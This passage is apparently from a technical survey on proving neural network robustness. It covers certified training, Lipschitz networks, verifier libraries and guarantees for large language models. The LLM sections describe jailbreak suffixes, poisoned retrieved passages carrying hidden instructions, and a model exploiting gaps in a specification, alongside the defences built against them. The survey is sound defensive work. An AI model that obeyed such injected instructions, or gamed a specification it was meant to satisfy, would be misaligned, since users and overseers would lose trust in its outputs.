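For the invented image above, the loss is 1.22 with α = 0.5, which De Palma used at 8/255, and 0.32 with α = 0.004, which De Palma used at 2/255. The second value is below the true worst-case loss of 0.37, so minimizing this loss does not guarantee a low worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network. Training only has to produce a network that the verifier can certify.

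A network trained this way can also learn from an adversarially trained one, the teacher. De Palma adds a term that pulls the values in the student's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. Averaged over six runs at 2/255, this raised standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 it improved only standard accuracy, by one point. Verifying the improved network on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 took an estimated 30 hours on one GPU, up from 20.

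Melis and colleagues train the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. In their direct comparison, this gave up to 5.40 percentage points higher certified accuracy than matching hidden layers. De Palma had found the opposite, but in that experiment the probabilities came from margins mixed with interval bounds. Melis and colleagues keep the teacher completely separate from the interval bounds, which may explain the difference.

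### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit

A different approach limits how fast the network's scores can change. Suppose the vector of scores f(x) has Lipschitz constant L in l2 distance, so that changing the input by d moves the scores by at most L·|d|. The margin between class j and class i is f_j − f_i, which is the product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in position j, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2. The margin can therefore change by at most √2 · L · |d|, and the prediction holds for every change smaller than

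r = m / (√2 · L),

where m is the margin over the runner-up. With m = 1.2 and L = 1, the radius is 1.2/1.414, or about 0.85. In the worst case the whole movement goes into lowering the winner by 0.6 and raising the runner-up by 0.6, which produces a tie.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L, the constant for the whole network. A weight matrix's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a distance, and a ReLU never increases a distance. In an ordinary network the product is enormous. Seven layers that each stretch distances by a factor of up to 3 give a bound of 2,187, so even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.003. The product can also be far larger than the true L. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the two together leave every input unchanged, but the product of their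 constants is 4.

GloRo ("globally robust"), which Klas Leino's group published in 2021, builds the Lipschitz limit into training. It adds an output that stands for "not certified". The score for this output is the runner-up's score plus the required radius times the Lipschitz constant of the margin, which is the gap between the top two scores. With scores of 3.0 and 1.8 and a network Lipschitz constant of L = 1, the margin's constant is √2 · L, or about 1.414. For a radius of 0.5, the extra score is 1.8 + 0.5 · 1.414 = 2.51, so the predicted class still has the highest score. For a radius of 1.0, the extra score is 3.21, so the prediction is not certified. Training with this extra output favors margins that are large relative to their Lipschitz constant. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because the constant grows by the same factor.

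*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) separately bounds how fast the margin between each pair of classes can change, which can give a larger certified radius. It multiplies the Lipschitz constants of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. Suppose the earlier layers have constant 1 and a two-class network ends in the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). The rows differ by a vector of length 1, so a margin of 1.2 certifies a radius of 1.2. Dividing the margin by √2 times the product of all the layers' constants gives only 0.69, because the last matrix can stretch its input by a factor of up to 1.22.

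The bounds on the constants need computing only once. After that, certifying each new input takes one ordinary run of the network and a few comparisons, whereas smoothing needs thousands of runs. Training can use quick estimates of the constants, but the final certificate needs guaranteed upper bounds.

Most Lipschitz networks certify robustness in l2 distance, but the same approach works for l∞. If each score can change by no more than the largest pixel change, then changing every pixel by up to r lowers the top score by at most r and raises the runner-up by at most r. The certified radius is therefore m/2, where m is the margin between the two scores. SortNet, from 2022, is a specialized architecture of this kind.

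### Results in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen's CIFAR-10 classifiers belong to the competition benchmark "Challenging Certified Training". It contains six networks, all trained with MTL-IBP using the open-source library CTRAIN. TinyImageNet is a set of 64 by 64 colour images in 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues report these figures for all six, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image:

| Dataset and l∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
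|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the same CNN-7 with ordinary training gets 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Training for certifiability therefore lowers standard accuracy by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 34 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 7 points on TinyImageNet.

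Other methods do better on two of the three tasks. On TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% certified accuracy with a differently tuned MTL-IBP network. At 8/255, SortNet reached 40.39% in a comparison by De Palma, about five percentage points more than any ReLU network there. The next table lists the highest certified accuracy from these works alongside results for the best adversarially trained CNN-7 from De Palma or Mao and colleagues, with standard accuracy in brackets.

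| Dataset and l∞ radius | Certified accuracy | Empirical robustness, CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 66.04% (83.54%) | 73.26% (88.23%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.39% (54.84%) | 42.48% (78.95%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.67% (39.75%) | 34.17% (47.18%) |

For networks of this size, the gap in robustness is 2 to 7 points, and at 8/255 the loss in standard accuracy is larger, at 24 points. The robustness gap is wider for much bigger networks. By 2024 Brian Bartoldson's group had reached about 74% empirical robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by adversarial training with large amounts of generated images. All certified results at that radius are more than 30 points lower.

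Published certified accuracies also tend to be too high, because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set. At radius 2/255, every resulting set of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy was worse than the one from tuning on the test set. Unequal tuning also distorts comparisons between methods. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best newer method's published lead over interval training was 0.52 percentage points, but it shrank to 0.15 when Mao and colleagues tuned both methods the same way.

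Anyone training a network for certification should expect to tune several methods on their own data. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and on TinyImageNet, Kaulen and colleagues found that SABR gave the best standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all four methods they compared had similar results, so the simplest is a reasonable start. A short verification time limit is enough for choosing between settings. Reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change which CIFAR-10 settings were best, and it cut the time needed to verify the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

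### What causes the gap

At a perturbation radius of 8/255, most of the loss in certified accuracy comes from training on loose bounds, and only a small part comes from verifiers failing to certify robust images. In Mao and colleagues' tests, an MTL-IBP network classified 36.02% of images correctly under attack and had a certified accuracy of 35.41%, so a perfect verifier could have added at most 0.61 points. At 2/255 the difference was 3.28 points, and the timeouts on Kaulen's wide network show that verification can matter more at that radius.

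Training has to restrict a network's weights to make interval bounds tight, and it can over-regularize the network by restricting them more than robustness requires. The evidence for this is strong at small radii. Mao and colleagues found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest propagation tightness, which was close to zero for the best ones. Interval bounds alone can certify almost nothing about such networks, so certifying them requires branch and bound. At a radius of 2/255, relaxing the restriction has raised certified accuracy from about 56% with tuned interval training to 66%. At 8/255, relaxing it has barely improved certified accuracy, and Mao and colleagues saw no clear relation between tightness and certified accuracy. Too little restriction can even lower certified accuracy.

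Limited network capacity does not seem to explain the results at 8/255, since widening the network could add little certified accuracy. Kaulen's wide network certified 34.60% of inputs and timed out on 1.32%, so even a perfect verifier could not certify more than 35.92%, less than half a point above the narrower network's proved figure. Certified training may instead leave existing capacity unused. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues found that every certified training method kept fewer neurons active than adversarial training did. Width helped slightly on TinyImageNet, where standard and certified accuracy each rose by more than half a point.

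**Overlap between classes.** Some altered images may really look like another class, which would limit any classifier. Bartoldson's group found that people classified only about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, partly because some no longer showed their original class. That might limit robust accuracy to about 90%, but it cannot explain a certified accuracy of 40%. Some images do seem hard for every method. Mao and colleagues compared six certified training methods on 10,000 MNIST test images at radius 0.3, and all six failed on the same 452 images. If their errors were independent, there would be practically no such images. But all six methods rely on interval bounds, so a weakness of those bounds could cause the same pattern.

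SortNet's lead at 8/255 suggests that combining ReLU networks with interval training limits certified accuracy at large radii. De Palma also suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited there. SortNet has no such lead at the smaller radius of 2/255, where it certified only 56.94%, nine points less than Kaulen's CNN-7. An architecture like SortNet is therefore worth trying for large l∞ radii, while SABR or MTL-IBP is a better starting point for small ones.

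## Guarantees for large language models

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. To write, it chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. Almost all large language models are transformers, networks in which each token's values depend on those of other tokens. Verifiers can handle small transformers but not the ones behind chat assistants. For those, the available guarantees cover a filter or voting procedure added around the model, the model's responses to a sample of prompts, or the code it writes.

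### What stands in the way of the usual proofs

Text cannot change by small amounts as pixels can. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore usually work on embeddings, here one list of numbers per token, and try to prove that the output stays the same for every embedding within a small distance of the original. As with the boxes around sentence embeddings, the set of embeddings covered may have little to do with real text. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A set that small contains no text except the original, so a certificate for it does not cover any change of wording.

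A transformer's attention layers are also hard to bound. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It multiplies one token's query by another's key to get a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values.

Both factors in each product depend on the input, so the scores contain curved terms like the product xy discussed earlier. When x and y lie between −1 and 1, the two linear lower bounds on xy, x + y − 1 and −x − y − 1, can each fall to −3, although xy never falls below −1. Their average is the constant −1, the exact minimum of xy. A standard method for transformers, published by Zhouxing Shi's group in 2020, always uses the same one of the two bounds. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*,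 Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) mix the bounds and search for the best proportions, much as α-CROWN searches for slopes. On six-layer transformers, this certified radii up to 3.6 times as large.

A verifier loses precision if it bounds each softmax weight separately. Suppose three weights lie between 0.45 and 0.70, 0.25 and 0.50, and 0.20 and 0.40. These ranges alone would allow the second weight to exceed the first. But the weights add up to 1, so the second is at most 1 − 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.35 and the third at most 0.30, and the first is always the largest. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) calculates the exact worst case for a weighted sum of softmax weights when only the range of each score is known. In the worst case, each score is always at either the minimum or maximum of its range, and sorting reduces the 2ⁿ combinations for n tokens to roughly n. The experiments cover small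 attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

These errors build up with depth. Zhang and colleagues bounded a four-layer test model one layer at a time and could certify 12.5% of their attention properties in the third layer and none in the fourth, although attacks had failed on 95% and 80% of them, respectively. Model size is also a practical limit, since Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that GPU memory already restricts the verification of much smaller networks.

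Limiting the Lipschitz constant avoids bound propagation but currently reduces accuracy too much. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a transformer with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 10 that predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly. Matching the ordinary model's 39.4% required a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius below 10⁻²⁶³.

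A verifier that could handle any transformer would still need a property to prove. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues point out in *BEAVER* (2025) that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Evaluations instead use an oracle, which is a program, such as a toxicity classifier, that judges each response. Any guarantee then applies to the oracle's verdict, which can be wrong.

### The largest transformers so far

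Liu and colleagues' method gives sound bounds for sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and for TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four layers. Each test varies the embedding of only one word. Ladner and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team greatly reduced the number of layers and attention heads in the competition's vision transformers because full-sized ones are too hard to verify.

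Zhang and colleagues used a much larger model, the 12-layer, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They tested whether the most probable next token stays the same when all the input embeddings change slightly. Of 50 inputs, they certified 98% at radius 0.0005, 92% at 0.001 and 40% at 0.002, in about 22 seconds each.

These GPT-2 results are not strict proofs because they rely on an estimated error. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the input and adds an allowance for the approximation error. A proven allowance exists but is far too large to be useful. For three layers of the small test model, it was about 125, while an estimate from random samples was 0.06. For GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues multiplied sampled estimates by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, attacks broke two certified inputs. Raising the factor to 2 removed both failures and lowered the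 share of inputs certified at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. No theorem shows that 2 is enough, so a stronger attack might still break a certified input.

### Erase-and-check

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should prevent. In 2023 Andy Zou's group automated the search for short strings of tokens that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. In response, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, the first certified defence against such attacks.

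Erase-and-check uses a filter, a separate classifier that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful. If an attacker appends seven tokens to a harmful request, erasing the last seven tokens recovers the original request, so a filter that recognizes that request as harmful catches the attack, whatever those tokens are.

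The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a received text of 30 tokens:

| Added tokens | Filter calls |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 1 + 20 = 21 |
| One block of up to 20 anywhere | 1 + 410 = 411 |
| Up to 3 anywhere, not necessarily together | 1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526 |
| Up to 6 anywhere, not necessarily together | 768,212 |

In the third row, there are 30 ways to erase one token, 435 to erase two and 4,060 to erase three. For this kind of attack, Kumar and colleagues found that checking a prompt with DistilBERT, a small and fast text classifier, took 0.32 seconds for up to two added tokens, 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six.

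The guaranteed detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts. Llama 2, a general language model used as the filter, recognized 92% of 520 harmful requests, so erase-and-check catches at least 92% of them under any attack within the limit. DistilBERT, after training on such requests, recognized all 120 in its test set. If those 120 are a random sample of harmful requests, we can be 95% confident only that its true detection rate is at least 97.5%. Without the erasing step, suffixes of 20 tokens made DistilBERT label every attacked harmful prompt as safe.

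More filter calls also mean more chances of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe texts, independently each time, 21 calls would reject 2% of safe prompts and 4,526 calls would reject 99%. Real false alarms increase less because versions of the same prompt are similar, so the filter's errors are far from independent. Training the filter on erased versions of safe prompts also reduces false alarms. With DistilBERT, erase-and-check still accepted over 99% of safe prompts when erasing up to six tokens.

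The certificate covers only added tokens. An attacker who rewords the request, or finds a harmful request that the filter doesn't recognize, doesn't need to add a suffix. The filter's accuracy on the full range of harmful requests therefore matters more to an operator than the number of tokens erased.

### Voting over altered prompts

SmoothLLM, also from 2023, adapts randomized smoothing to prompts. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the model on each copy and follows the majority on whether to comply. Suppose each altered copy defeats the attack with probability a. With N independent copies, the vote defeats it with probability

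Σ C(N, t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal statement. For ten copies and a = 0.8, the result is 99.4%. For a = 0.4 it is 37%, so the vote makes matters worse when most copies fail to stop the attack.

The original certificate's formula for *a* assumes that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters of its suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because attack success falls gradually as more characters change. It assumes instead that, even then, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − *ε*. If 80% of the copies have at least *k* changed characters and *ε* is 0.3, *a* may be as low as 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the ten-copy guarantee drops from 99.4% to 76%.

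The value of ε comes from tests with known attacks, so the guarantee may not hold for an attack designed to survive random changes. The l2 certificate for images does not depend on how known attacks behave.

Deleting tokens at random can give text a certificate of that kind. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses deletion because Gaussian noise is not defined for tokens. The system's own instructions and the chat template, which marks who is speaking, have to stay intact, or the application stops working properly.

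Random deletion protects well only against short attacks. If each token is deleted with probability 0.9, all of an attacker's 20 tokens disappear in only 12% of copies, so the majority vote is not guaranteed. Raising the probability to 0.97 increases that share to 54%, which is just enough for a guarantee if the vote is nearly unanimous. But less than one token of a 30-token request then remains on average, which is rarely enough for a model to understand the request.

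As with images, voting requires running the model once for every copy, but it doesn't require access to the weights. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences in general and presents one that also works with closed models.

### Voting over retrieved documents

Many assistants search a collection of documents and give the model the best-matching passages along with the question. An attacker who can add documents may plant one with a false answer or hidden instructions. If the model reads all the passages together, one poisoned passage can change the whole response.

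RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang's group published in 2024, has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, in the simplest version by a vote. If seven of ten passages lead to answer A, two to answer B and one to no answer, replacing two of the passages that support A could change the vote from 7 against 2 to 5 against 4, and A would still win. Replacing three could make it 4 against 5. The answer is certified against two poisoned passages, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same passage.

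This method takes ten short model runs instead of one long one, and it works badly for questions whose answer combines facts from several passages. The certificate also assumes a limit on how many poisoned passages reach the top ten. If anyone can add documents to the collection, an attacker may write enough passages to fill all ten places, so the operator needs some other control, such as a limit on passages per source.

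### Bounds over a distribution of prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues bound the probability that an oracle accepts a model's response to a given prompt. Their program, BEAVER, repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished response and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. The oracle judges each finished response. If accepted responses have a total probability of 0.55, rejected ones 0.25 and unfinished ones 0.20, the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.55 and 0.75. The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, and BEAVER does not use sampling.

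The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable response was provably below 90%, and as safe if it was provably at least 90%. In the toxicity test, Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 279 of 300 prompts and safe on one, while Qwen3-4B was risky on 54 and safe on 142. Each prompt took about two minutes. A method that sampled whole responses certified far fewer prompts as risky, because repeated samples of a likely response add no information.

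The prompts were random combinations of requests and adversarial instructions, so the counts also support statistical bounds for all such combinations. In a privacy test, a prompt was risky if it made the model output a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the combinations in that test were risky for every model. A similar calculation from Qwen3-4B's 142 safe prompts shows that at least 41% of the toxicity combinations were safe for that model.

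A prompt that counts as safe can still produce a toxic response up to one time in ten, which is too often for a service that answers millions of prompts. Attackers choose their prompts instead of drawing them at random, so a certificate that 99% of a distribution is safe still leaves them the other 1%. BEAVER limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens because the number of likely continuations grows quickly with length. It also needs the model's token probabilities. It is therefore most useful to developers and users of open models who want to compare models on short outputs.

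Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether a reasoning model's final answer follows its written reasoning. In a coding test, when two models drafted secure code in their reasoning, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Checking only the reasoning would have missed these cases, so a check has to cover the code the user receives.

### Proving the output instead of the model

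A program is much easier to specify than a conversation, and a proof about a program holds however the program was written. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes using powerful networks to discover algorithms and then running only verified code. A person writes the specification, a model writes both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small proof checker verifies the proof. In early experiments with three languages that have proof tools, this succeeded for 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. When people supplied the program and the model wrote only the proof, the success rate was 96%, up from 68% a year earlier.

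When a language model writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, the model's weights don't need to be verified, because a correct proof checker rejects every false proof, even from a model trying to deceive. But the model can exploit a gap in the specification. For example, if the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

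For controllers, the model can supply a certificate such as a Lyapunov function, a quantity that always falls as the system approaches its target. Suppose a controller reduces an error x to 0.8x at each step. Then x² falls by 36% each time, which proves that the error shrinks towards zero. Finding such a function for a complicated system is hard, but checking it is much easier. If the controller is a neural network, the check is again a bounding problem, as in the quadrotor stability proofs with α,β-CROWN. A plan, such as a schedule for power stations, can similarly be checked against a model of the grid.

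David Dalrymple and colleagues generalized this approach in 2024 as "guaranteed safe AI". Their framework has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. A "gatekeeper" would allow an AI system's actions only if they had such a proof.

*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to demonstrate gatekeepers in areas such as energy and supply chains. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that the plan changed because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The faster progress led the programme to move £18 million from training specialized models to building open-source tools for modelling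 and proof. Gatekeepers also offer no protection when someone runs a model without one, and ARIA reports that progress disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

The programme cancelled a planned funding call for physical systems and now focuses first on cybersecurity. One precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a manned helicopter. Writing verification proofs by hand took too much work for large systems, but AI could remove that obstacle.

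### Whether the world can be specified

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof covers only a model of the world, and the physical and social world is too complicated to model well enough. In the small case of ACAS Xu, Bak and Tran found collisions despite the properties proved for its networks, and their own model still assumed perfect sensors. Social harm is even harder to model, since the same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, and no formula over the text can distinguish the two uses.

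Ammann accepts part of this objection: as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. In response, the revised programme begins with software and hardware, where specifications can be exact, and represents uncertainty explicitly elsewhere. A specification might limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and the model might use probability ranges where exact values are unknown. During operation, a monitor would compare observations with the model, and a verified backup controller could take over if they disagree.

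This reply is convincing for systems with measurable states and a safe fallback. For example, power grid operators can measure voltage and frequency, and a monitor can detect when these leave the modelled range. The reply is much weaker for harms that appear only after an action is irreversible, and for harms that nobody thought to include, because a range of probabilities doesn't cover a mechanism missing from the model.

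Verified code also cannot replace every neural network. Tegmark conjectures that smarter networks will be able to turn a growing share of what they know into code, but nobody has a formal definition of a runway in a photograph or of good advice. A system that recognizes runways will therefore still contain a network that needs its own certificate. Operators of systems that give advice have to rely on filters, statistical bounds and tests, because there is no full specification to prove.

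## Choosing and running the open-source libraries

Most programs that prove properties of neural networks are free to download, though several need a commercial solver or MATLAB. Some packages only compute bounds and leave the rest to the user's code. Others take a network and a property, attack the network, compute bounds, split the problem into cases and return a verdict.

### The main packages

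Ladner and colleagues list the hardware and paid software that each tool in the 2026 competition uses. The table also includes packages that did not compete. Gurobi is a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, and MATLAB is a commercial programming environment.

| Package | Method | Networks | Hardware | Licence and paid software | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| auto_LiRPA | interval, CROWN and α-CROWN bounds | most PyTorch networks, including transformers | CPU or GPU | BSD 3-clause | code changed in June 2026 |
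| α,β-CROWN | auto_LiRPA's bounds plus branch and bound and cuts | as auto_LiRPA | CPU or GPU | public code; Gurobi for some problems | won every competition from 2021 to 2026 |
| NeuralSAT | bounds inside a logical search that learns from dead ends | entered all 24 main benchmarks | GPU | public code; Gurobi | same code in 2025 and 2026 |
| Marabou | linear programming with case splits | mainly piecewise-linear | CPU | modified BSD | tutorial in July 2026; Python guide outdated |
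| PyRAT | zonotopes plus branch and bound | convolutional, recurrent, transformers | CPU or GPU | closed source; free for academic research | added VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2026 |
| NNV | star sets | convolutional, recurrent, graph networks, controllers | mainly CPU | public code; MATLAB | third major version |
| n2v | star sets and zonotopes | PyTorch networks | CPU or GPU | open source, nothing to buy | new in 2026 |
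| CORA | zonotopes | classifiers and controllers | GPU | public code; MATLAB | competed in 2025 and 2026 |
| Luna | interval, CROWN and α-CROWN bounds in C++ | fully connected and convolutional | CPU or GPU | public code | new in 2026 |
| CTRAIN | certified training | image classifiers | GPU | open source | trained networks for the 2026 competition |
| Auto-Verify | runs a portfolio of verifiers | depends on the verifier | depends on the verifier | BSD 3-clause | version 1.0.0, one maintainer |
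| MATLAB's interface | runs α,β-CROWN from MATLAB | PyTorch and ONNX files | as α,β-CROWN | MATLAB and its Deep Learning Toolbox | MathWorks product |

α,β-CROWN is the natural first choice for a new project, given its competition record and the range of layers it accepts. Engineers who want bounds inside their own programs can call auto_LiRPA directly. According to auto_LiRPA's documentation, its bounds are differentiable, so a training loop can optimize them like any other loss. The library can also bound the effect of changes to a network's weights instead of its inputs. MathWorks offers the same verifier to engineers who work in MATLAB, and warns that its complete mode can add a lot of memory use and running time.

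The other packages suit narrower needs. NNV and CORA can analyse a neural controller together with the physical system it steers. Marabou works well for small networks with unusual conditions, because users can add equations between any of the network's values through its Python interface. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, a July 2026 tutorial (Isac, 2026), also shows an option that makes Marabou write out a proof when a property holds, though not in the mode that spreads the work over several processors.

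According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), CEA, a French public research organization, has developed PyRAT since 2019. On a CPU, PyRAT accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations. Most leading verifiers do not, and LeCates and Wu state that their own tool, Luna, doesn't either. Luna is meant for developers who want α-CROWN bounds inside a C++ program without starting Python. On benchmarks from the 2025 competition, its bounds were at least as tight as auto_LiRPA's, and it was generally faster. However, Luna supports far fewer operations and can optimize slopes for ReLUs but not for sigmoids.

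Some tools describe weaker results in the same terms as proofs. For networks too large for star sets, NNV and n2v can switch to conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SobolBox, another 2026 competitor, prints "unsat" when sampling and optimization find no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound. Anyone who needs a proof has to check which method produced the answer.

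### Upkeep and older code

University groups write most of these packages, and a package can rank well for a while without further work. NeuralSAT's team submitted the same version of its code to the competition in 2025 and 2026. It placed second in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and fourth in 2026, when there were more entrants and the benchmarks were different.

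Packaging is another weak point. The developers of the specification language Vehicle considered many verifiers as back ends but support only Marabou. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* records that they rejected α,β-CROWN in April 2023 because it had no numbered versions or installable package, and its installation script was for a single release of Ubuntu Linux. A team that builds on α,β-CROWN should therefore record the exact commit (the identifier of one state of the code) and keep its own copy. The same precaution makes sense for auto_LiRPA. OpenTrain's *Fast certified robust training with short warmup* lists a code change on 11 June 2026 but reports finding no automatic tests that run after each change.

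ERAN, the ETH Zurich verifier that many older papers used, needs Gurobi and has no automatic tests, according to Vehicle. It did not enter the 2025 or 2026 competition. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, treats a later verifier, MN-BaB, as its replacement. ERAN's repository is still useful for its trained networks, and 60 of the 79 networks in König's experiments came from it.

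DNNV, which translates one problem into the formats of several verifiers, is harder to keep using. Ecosyste.ms' *Deep Neural Network Verification* lists Python 3.7 to 3.9 as supported, while auto_LiRPA's *Installation* lists 3.11 as the minimum, so the two cannot run in the same Python environment. Python 3.9 also stopped receiving security fixes in October 2025.

DeepMind's jax_verify is an older option for computing bounds for networks written in JAX, Google's numerical library. It is safest used only to reproduce published results, with the Python and JAX versions from when those results were published. Two other JAX verifiers, Bright and Agate, entered the 2026 competition, but both are still in development. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks.

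The original code for randomized smoothing dates from 2019. Its core is so short that rewriting it for a current version of PyTorch is easier than recreating the old environment. The earlier worked example can serve as a test of the rewritten code. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, 99,000 votes out of 100,000 must give a radius of 1.15.

### A run from start to finish

Suppose an engineer has a PyTorch classifier for CIFAR-10 and wants to prove that its answer on one image stays correct within an l∞ radius of 2/255.

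Before exporting the network from PyTorch to an ONNX file, the engineer switches it to evaluation mode, because some layers behave differently during training, and removes any final softmax layer. Softmax doesn't change which class scores highest, but it makes the bounds looser. Comparing the PyTorch and ONNX versions' scores on a few hundred images catches most export errors.

Rescaling the inputs is a common source of mistakes. If the program subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25 before calling the network, a radius of 2/255 on the original image becomes 8/255 on the network's input. An engineer who writes 2/255 into the property file has certified a radius of only 0.5/255 on the original image. Including the rescaling in the exported network avoids the problem.

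A short script can write the property as a VNN-LIB file, with a lower and upper limit for each of the 3,072 inputs and the nine comparisons between classes. The limits should stay between 0 and 1, since no image has pixels outside that range. VNN-COMP's website links to notebooks from a January 2026 workshop that show how to create both files and run verifiers on them.

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack starts from a random image in the allowed set, repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most reduces the margin, and moves any pixel that leaves its allowed range back to the edge. A few dozen restarts usually take seconds. If one succeeds, the property is false, so there is no need to attempt a proof.

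**Try cheap bounds.** This code applies auto_LiRPA to the two-neuron network from the explanation of bound propagation:

```python
import torch
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor, PerturbationLpNorm

net = torch.nn.Sequential(
    torch.nn.Linear(2, 2), torch.nn.ReLU(), torch.nn.Linear(2, 1))
with torch.no_grad():
    net[0].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]]))
    net[0].bias.zero_()
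    net[2].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[-1., -1.]]))
    net[2].bias.fill_(2.5)

centre = torch.zeros(1, 2)
square = BoundedTensor(centre, PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"), eps=1.0))
bounded = BoundedModule(net, centre)
for method in ("IBP", "backward"):
    low, high = bounded.compute_bounds(x=(square,), method=method)
    print(method, low.item())
```

The lower limits should be −1.5 from intervals ("IBP") and −0.5 from linear bounds ("backward"), as in the hand calculation. The same few lines of code work for much larger networks. The auto_LiRPA quick-start page links to a demonstration on an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10.

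For a classifier, the program should bound the differences between scores rather than each score separately. If the correct class's score lies between 2 and 5 and a rival's between 1 and 4, the ranges overlap, so they can't prove that the correct class wins, even if its score is always exactly 1 higher. LeCates and Wu describe the usual solution of adding a last layer that computes the differences. The layer is linear, so it adds no approximation error.

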